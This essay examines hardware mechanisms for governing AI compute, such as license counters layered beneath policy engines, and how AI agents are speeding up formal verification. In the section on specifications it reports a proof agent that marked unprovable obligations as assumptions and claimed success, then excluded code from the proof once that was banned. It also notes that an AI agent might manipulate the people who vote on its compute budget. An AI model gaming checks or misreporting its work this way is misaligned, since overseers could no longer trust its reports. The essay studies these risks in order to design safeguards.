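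AI agents have since made proofs much easier to produce. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* still showed language models failing to prove a sample theorem from seL4, even after several rounds of corrections. By July, Kan, Kan and Ertel reported in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* that an agent had proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a library for verifying programs whose parts run at the same time. The agent needed about 380 hours of model time and no expert help. It also proved 217 lemmas about parts of Rust's standard library. But people had already done a substantial part of the work by stating every lemma and dividing the larger results into manageable steps.

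In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), agents wrote security software in SPARK, including encryption and secure messaging, and proved 49,280 obligations about it. Philipp estimates that supervising them took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable work by hand. This ratio comes from a single comparison, in which about six hours of supervision replaced six weeks of a junior developer's time. If it held for seL4, 20 person-years would shrink to between six months and a year.

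The agents' results were weaker for ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard, which is the part a license counter would need most. They proved only that the code had no run-time errors, and relied on official test cases to show that it computed the right answers.

#### Hardware

Ding and colleagues at Nvidia and the University of California, Los Angeles, used AI agents to find helper assertions for circuits. They tested 587 properties that existing tools struggled to prove, in designs of up to 118,900 lines. Their system proved an average of 80.5 per cent of the properties across 13 families of designs, compared with 36.4 per cent for the same AI model in an ordinary coding agent. It proved between half and two-thirds of the properties in three families of GPU memory hubs from commercial designs.

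Their system also makes revisions faster to check. With the helpers, a standard commercial tool rechecked the properties of ten commercial designs in 1.6 to 21 minutes each. Without them, it had found no full proof for any of the ten after 12 hours. Engineers could repeat the check after each design change, although a larger change might require new helpers.

In *QiMeng-TheoremV*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that complete circuits match separate reference models. Their agents wrote the proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The proofs covered four floating-point units, an arithmetic unit from an open-source Nvidia accelerator and the small PicoRV32 processor. Each proof took 7 to 30 hours. This method seems well suited to a counter's signature circuit, which also has to match a reference algorithm.

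The PicoRV32 result is the most relevant to policy engines, because a simple policy engine could use a processor of that size. The agents took 13 hours to compare PicoRV32 with the official model of 38 basic RISC-V instructions. They found a fault in the FENCE instruction, which could wrongly set a register to zero. The method does not yet handle circuits with several clocks, which AI chips probably have.

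Engineers can also verify a larger processor if they design it for proof. In *Modular Deductive Verification of a GPU Hardware Implementation*, Lee (2026) wrote a GPU design in a language built into a proof assistant and proved that the design follows its instruction set. This is evidence that new designs can be verified, but it doesn't show whether the GPUs that Nvidia already sells can be.

#### What cheaper proofs change

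Proofs that take less work help policy engines most, because policy engines have the most logic to prove and the most updates to check. If an agent can prove a new policy in a day or two, the authorizer can require a proof with each policy when new ones are issued every three months. Dalrymple's ten-minute updates would leave only enough time to recheck a small change.

Proofs can also help parties who distrust one another. Before signing a policy, each keyholder can run the proof through its own checker, without having to trust the person or AI model that wrote the proof. The keyholder still has to understand and accept the statement that the proof establishes.

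### Whether the specification is right

The specification that code is proved against can be wrong even when the proof is correct. Philipp's agents wrote code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The code combined two values in the wrong order when it created encryption keys, but it passed every proof because nobody had specified the order. The mistake appeared only when the program exchanged encrypted messages with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

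A license counter could have a similar fault. Suppose its specification requires a valid signature and an unused license number but doesn't require the license to match the chip's identity. Engineers could prove that the circuit meets this specification, yet one license would work on every chip. A careful reviewer would probably notice the omission in a one-page specification.

Reviewers have more to read with policy code and less to compare it with, because a new treaty rule has no existing implementation comparable to OpenSSH. Two teams could write separate programs from the treaty's text and compare the programs' outputs, but this would roughly double the programming work. A specification can also take more work to review than the design itself. In Lean, the PicoRV32 processor takes up 1,240 lines, while the official RISC-V instruction model takes up 56,482.

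Engineers can't prove that a chip enforces a rule unless the rule is stated exactly. "No operation at zero allowance" is exact, but "no training disguised as inference" is exact only if someone defines both activities in terms of what the chip can measure. Engineers can prove that a classifier's code runs as written, but not that it will correctly classify kinds of jobs that don't exist yet.

AI agents can also succeed by weakening what they have to prove. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some obligations, it marked them as assumptions and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded sections of code from the proof. Automatic checks can catch some of these shortcuts. Kan and colleagues' software rejects unfinished proofs and altered lemmas, and Ding and colleagues check that an agent has added no assumptions about the circuit.

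Such checks cannot supply a missing property. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) warns that formal checking is of little use if the properties do not capture what the designers intended. In Ding and colleagues' tests, human experts wrote or reviewed the properties, and the team does not claim that its system could approve a design without such experts.

### Whether the silicon matches

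A hardware proof covers a description of a circuit, which design software turns into gates and then into a layout. A factory then prints the layout on silicon using patterns called masks. A software fault or a hostile employee could change the circuit at any of these steps. Cao and colleagues' translation into Lean could also contain errors, since they tested it thoroughly but did not prove it correct.

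*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends auditing the final layout, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of the manufactured chips. Petrie and Aarne similarly suggest comparing an open guarantee-processor design with scans of randomly chosen chips. If a fraction p of the chips has been altered, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one chip in 100 had an altered circuit, inspectors would need to examine 299 chips for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If one in 1,000 did, they would need to examine 2,995. A change to the masks would affect every chip, so examining one would be enough if the inspectors could recognise the change. Sampling is therefore best at finding backdoors that affect a whole production run. It can't detect changes that an owner later makes to other chips.

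A circuit that looks correct in images may still be flawed. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* notes that random number generators are difficult to verify, and a predictable one might let an owner reuse licenses. This is another reason to include some blocks that use stored counts.

For a policy engine, inspectors also have to confirm which software is running. They can compare its hash with the hash of the version they reviewed, but the chip itself produces the attestation of the running software's hash, so they can rely on it only if they already trust the hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest running some or all of the policy logic on FPGAs, whose regular structure might make physical changes easier to find.

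Although a policy engine contains more logic, its hardware could be easier for a rival state to inspect than a counter spread across an AI chip. To check the counter, inspectors need the accelerator's layout, which manufacturers treat as a trade secret. They could do without that layout if the policy engine ran on a separate guarantee processor with an interlock, although they would still have to check the interlock and the enclosure.

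## Designs that put a fixed counter beneath a policy engine

Engineers can prove more about a license counter than about a policy engine, but a counter cannot follow new rules. A chip could contain both, arranged so that a flaw in the policy engine's code would leave the counter's limit in place. A hardwired counter would control the final permission to run, and the policy engine could restrict that permission further but never extend it. Several proposals specify parts of this design, but nobody appears to have specified all of it, so the combination described here is inferred from those proposals.

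### Two switches in series

The chip's arithmetic would run only while the counter had some allowance left and the policy engine approved the work. Either part could stop the chip, and neither could start it alone. The chip therefore stops at whichever limit it reaches first:

permitted work = min(license allowance, policy limit)

The license allowance is the amount stated on the license that the counter has accepted. The policy limit is the amount of the owner's work that the engine would approve over the same period. The counter and the engine act as two switches in series, so work stops when it reaches either limit. The hardware therefore doesn't have to calculate the lower of the two limits or measure them in the same unit.

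The engine could pass licenses to the counter but could not increase the allowance itself, because the counter checks each license's signature. Licenses and policy code would need different signing keys, because anyone who stole a shared key could sign both permissive code and unlimited licenses.

### Four cases

Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and has a license for 10²¹ operations, while the policy allows 4 × 10²⁰ over the same period.

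| Case | License allowance | Policy limit | Permitted work | Running time at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts work | 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10²⁰ | 4.6 days |
| An attacker controls the engine | 10²¹ | None | 10²¹ | 11.6 days |
| The engine wrongly refuses all work | 10²¹ | 0 | 0 | None |
| The license runs out | 0 | Any | 0 | None |

An attacker who controls the engine gets two and a half times as much work as the policy allows. If the engine also handled the licenses, the same attack would remove the limit altogether.

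The counter's limit applies to each license, though, and a compromised engine could obtain the next license by falsely reporting compliance. If the authorizer took a year to notice, the chip could use about 31 licenses. The authorizer would at least know the maximum amount of work the chip could have done, because it issued every license.

The counter also limits the amount of work but not the kind. If the engine was enforcing a ban on large training runs, an attacker could use the whole allowance on one. Ten thousand such chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations with one license each. Smaller licenses would reduce the attacker's gain. With a license for 5 × 10²⁰ operations, the attacker could do only a quarter more work than the policy allows, but the authorizer could not relax the policy much without also issuing more licenses.

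When the licensed amount of use runs out, the chip stops, regardless of what the policy engine does. The counter can enforce an expiry date as reliably only if it has its own clock that the engine cannot set back.

### Wrongful refusal and leaks

The counter cannot keep a chip running if the engine wrongly blocks it. A faulty policy update could halt every chip that installed it, even with valid licenses loaded. A second layer also adds another way for a chip to stop by mistake. If the counter had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly stopping the chip in a given year and the engine had an independent 2 per cent chance, the combined chance would be about 3 per cent.

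Designers could let the chip run on the counter alone whenever the engine stopped responding, but an owner could then escape the policy by disabling the engine. A safer remedy would be a special license that let the chip run on the counter alone for a small allowance, which the authorizer could issue after a bad update. This license would need a route to the counter that did not pass through the failed engine, and anyone who stole the license key could then bypass the policy too.

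*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design in which the circuits that respond to tampering are separate from the flexible guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely. These circuits wipe secret keys or permanently disable the chip. If a layered chip used the same separation, malicious policy code could stop the chip but could not use those circuits to destroy it.

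The counter does not prevent data leaks. A compromised engine that can read the chip's memory could copy a model's weights within seconds, long before the allowance ran out. Even an empty allowance might not stop the copying, because an engine that delivers licenses has to keep working when the allowance is zero. Designers could restrict what the engine can read and send, but this would also rule out policies that depend on the restricted data.

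Licensing opens a small channel for leaks. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* estimates that a chip must send out about 10 kB of nonces per license request, and acknowledges that this may worry operators of disconnected data centres. Nonces are random, so encrypted stolen data would look like them. If the engine carries the nonces, it could replace some of them with data, although the blocks whose nonces it replaced would then receive no valid license. Smuggling out a 140 GB model this way would take 14 million requests, so an owner could easily prevent it by limiting requests. That would be much harder for a 256-bit encryption key, which would fit into two 128-bit nonces.

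### Checking the interface

The layered design makes the counter easier to verify because engineers can treat everything the engine sends as arbitrary input, as they would the contents of a rule table. A proof of the counter's properties then holds for every policy, including a malicious one, so a new policy does not require a new proof.

That proof covers only the connections the engineers included in their model. A processor that manages an AI chip may also control its clocks and voltage, so it could disturb the counter without sending it a message. Ansari lists Plundervolt among the attacks on Intel's SGX, a protected area inside some processors. In that attack, researchers used the processor's own voltage controls to cause errors in protected calculations. A policy engine that controlled the whole chip's voltage could try to disturb thousands of security blocks at once, which would weaken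 the advantage of having many.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests randomising the timing of each block's checks and adding detectors that reset the allowance when they sense interference. Keeping the counter's power and clock out of the engine's control would be safer.

Engineers also have to check how much computation the engine could perform without a license. It must run before the first license arrives, so at least part of it has to operate outside the counter's control. If the engine had 1/192 of the chip's computing power, as Petrie and Aarne would like, 100,000 compromised engines on chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations per second could in principle perform 10²⁵ unmetered operations in about 222 days. To prevent this, designers could put the engine's heavy arithmetic under the counter's control too, leaving only a small control core to run without a license.

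### What the published designs specify

The CNAS outline comes closest to this arrangement. Its security module holds the permission to run, and the firmware above it helps enforce more detailed limits on what the owner may do. The lower layer is fixed only if updates cannot change the module's own logic.

Unlike the simple counter, the module in this outline also checks the firmware version, which forces owners to install fixes. A layered chip could do the same if its start-up hardware supplied the engine's version to the counter. The counter could not rely on the engine's own report, which an attacker might falsify.

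In the design by Petrie and Aarne, the guarantee processor both checks licenses and runs the policy code, so a flaw that gave an attacker control of this processor would remove both limits. Their option of having three processors vote on each decision would help against a backdoor hidden by one manufacturer, but not against a bug in the code, because all three would run the same instructions.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* specifies only the lower layer. It mentions future work on licenses that permit only certain model weights or approved workloads, but does not describe a policy engine above the blocks. Building such rules into the blocks would make the blocks larger and harder to prove correct.

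| Proposal | What holds the limit on running | What a flaw in flexible code could remove |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | A hardened security module | The detailed rules, but not the license check if the module is fixed |
| Petrie and Aarne | The guarantee processor | The rules and the license check |
| *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* | Thousands of hardwired blocks | Nothing, because the blocks run no policy code |
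| *Resourced Authority* | A programmable flexHEG layer | The safety ceiling and the budget |

#### Ansari's hybrid

Ansari compares three places to put a metering mechanism and suggests a "hybrid strategy" that uses different designs in different settings rather than layering them on one chip. Performance counters would be used in the near term for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors would be used for international verification, which needs more assurance.

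This hybrid does not use the embedded blocks, although Ansari lists both hardware off-switches and flexHEG verification among the core mechanisms for a treaty. The two are complementary because the blocks provide redundancy and the enclosure provides a single boundary to harden. That is a reason to put one beneath the other, but Ansari does not propose this.

#### The ceiling in Resourced Authority

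*Resourced Authority*, from August 2026, contains the closest published formula. It describes how people affected by an AI agent could decide how much computation the agent receives. Supporters and objectors contribute units of a special currency. For each side, the scheme adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the total, so that many small contributors can outweigh one large one. Five supporters who contribute 4 units each produce a score of (5 × 2)² = 100, while one objector who contributes 36 produces a score of 36. Net support is therefore 64. The agent then receives

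released compute = D × min(Γ, ρ(net support, μ)).

Here D is 1 if the agent has permission to run and 0 if not. The function ρ converts support into computation, at a rate that depends on a subsidy μ. The ceiling Γ comes from independent safety evaluations, and no contribution can raise it. A signed license carries the resulting budget to the chip.

The ceiling matters because the agent might manipulate the people who vote on it, a risk the paper treats as its central unsolved problem. The agent could not receive more than Γ, however much support it gained.

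The formula resembles the layered arrangement, but *Resourced Authority* assigns the ceiling to the programmable flexHEG layer. It describes the ceiling as holding "in silicon", which is true only if an attacker cannot change the layer's code. The scheme also recertifies the ceiling for each period, so designers could not simply build one permanent value into the circuit.

A counter beneath the engine could solve both problems. The body that certifies the ceiling would issue it as the counter's license, and the policy engine would enforce the smaller budget set by the vote. If the engine were compromised, it might fail to enforce that budget, but the counter would still enforce the ceiling. The paper does not propose this division.

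### From firmware to hardware

Several proposals would introduce on-chip controls in stages. In 2024 Petrie suggested starting with a firmware license counter and moving to a hardware version on new chips. Both would use licenses with the same structure, so regulators could keep the same approval process. The later embedded design makes the transition harder because each of a chip's thousands of blocks needs a license made for its own latest nonce. Officials could still keep the same process for approving owners, but the software that issues licenses would have to change.

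CNAS would start with firmware licenses on chips exported to places with a high risk of diversion, then move to chips that show evidence of tampering, and finally to chips that resist it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* outlines a similar sequence for policy engines. The first stage would use confidential computing and custom network cards, protected by locks, seals and cameras. Governments could later require the system for some uses, and purpose-built enclosures would come last. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to AI data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that the results could be ready to deploy within one to three years.

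These plans mostly strengthen the protection around a mechanism rather than add a fixed layer beneath it. Petrie suggests that a later firmware update could add more detailed controls, but on a chip without a hardware counter, those controls would probably share firmware with the license check, so one flaw could defeat both. It would be better to move the license check into hardware in the next generation of chips and leave the detailed rules in firmware.

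Time may be short for the hardware stage. Governments can require such features today because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari estimates that this leverage could weaken by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. Ansari also uses a CNAS figure of five and a half to eight years for a hardware mechanism to reach widespread deployment. If work began in January 2027, that would happen between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

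CNAS points out that governments could require the features early and leave them unused until needed. This is difficult with a hardwired counter, which starts at zero and needs a license from the first day. A setting to switch the counter off would give attackers a way around it. The authorizer could instead issue very large licenses during quiet periods, but could not revoke them in an emergency.

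Older chips would remain in use during the change, and an owner who had broken their firmware could move forbidden work to them. The counters in newer chips would not limit that work.
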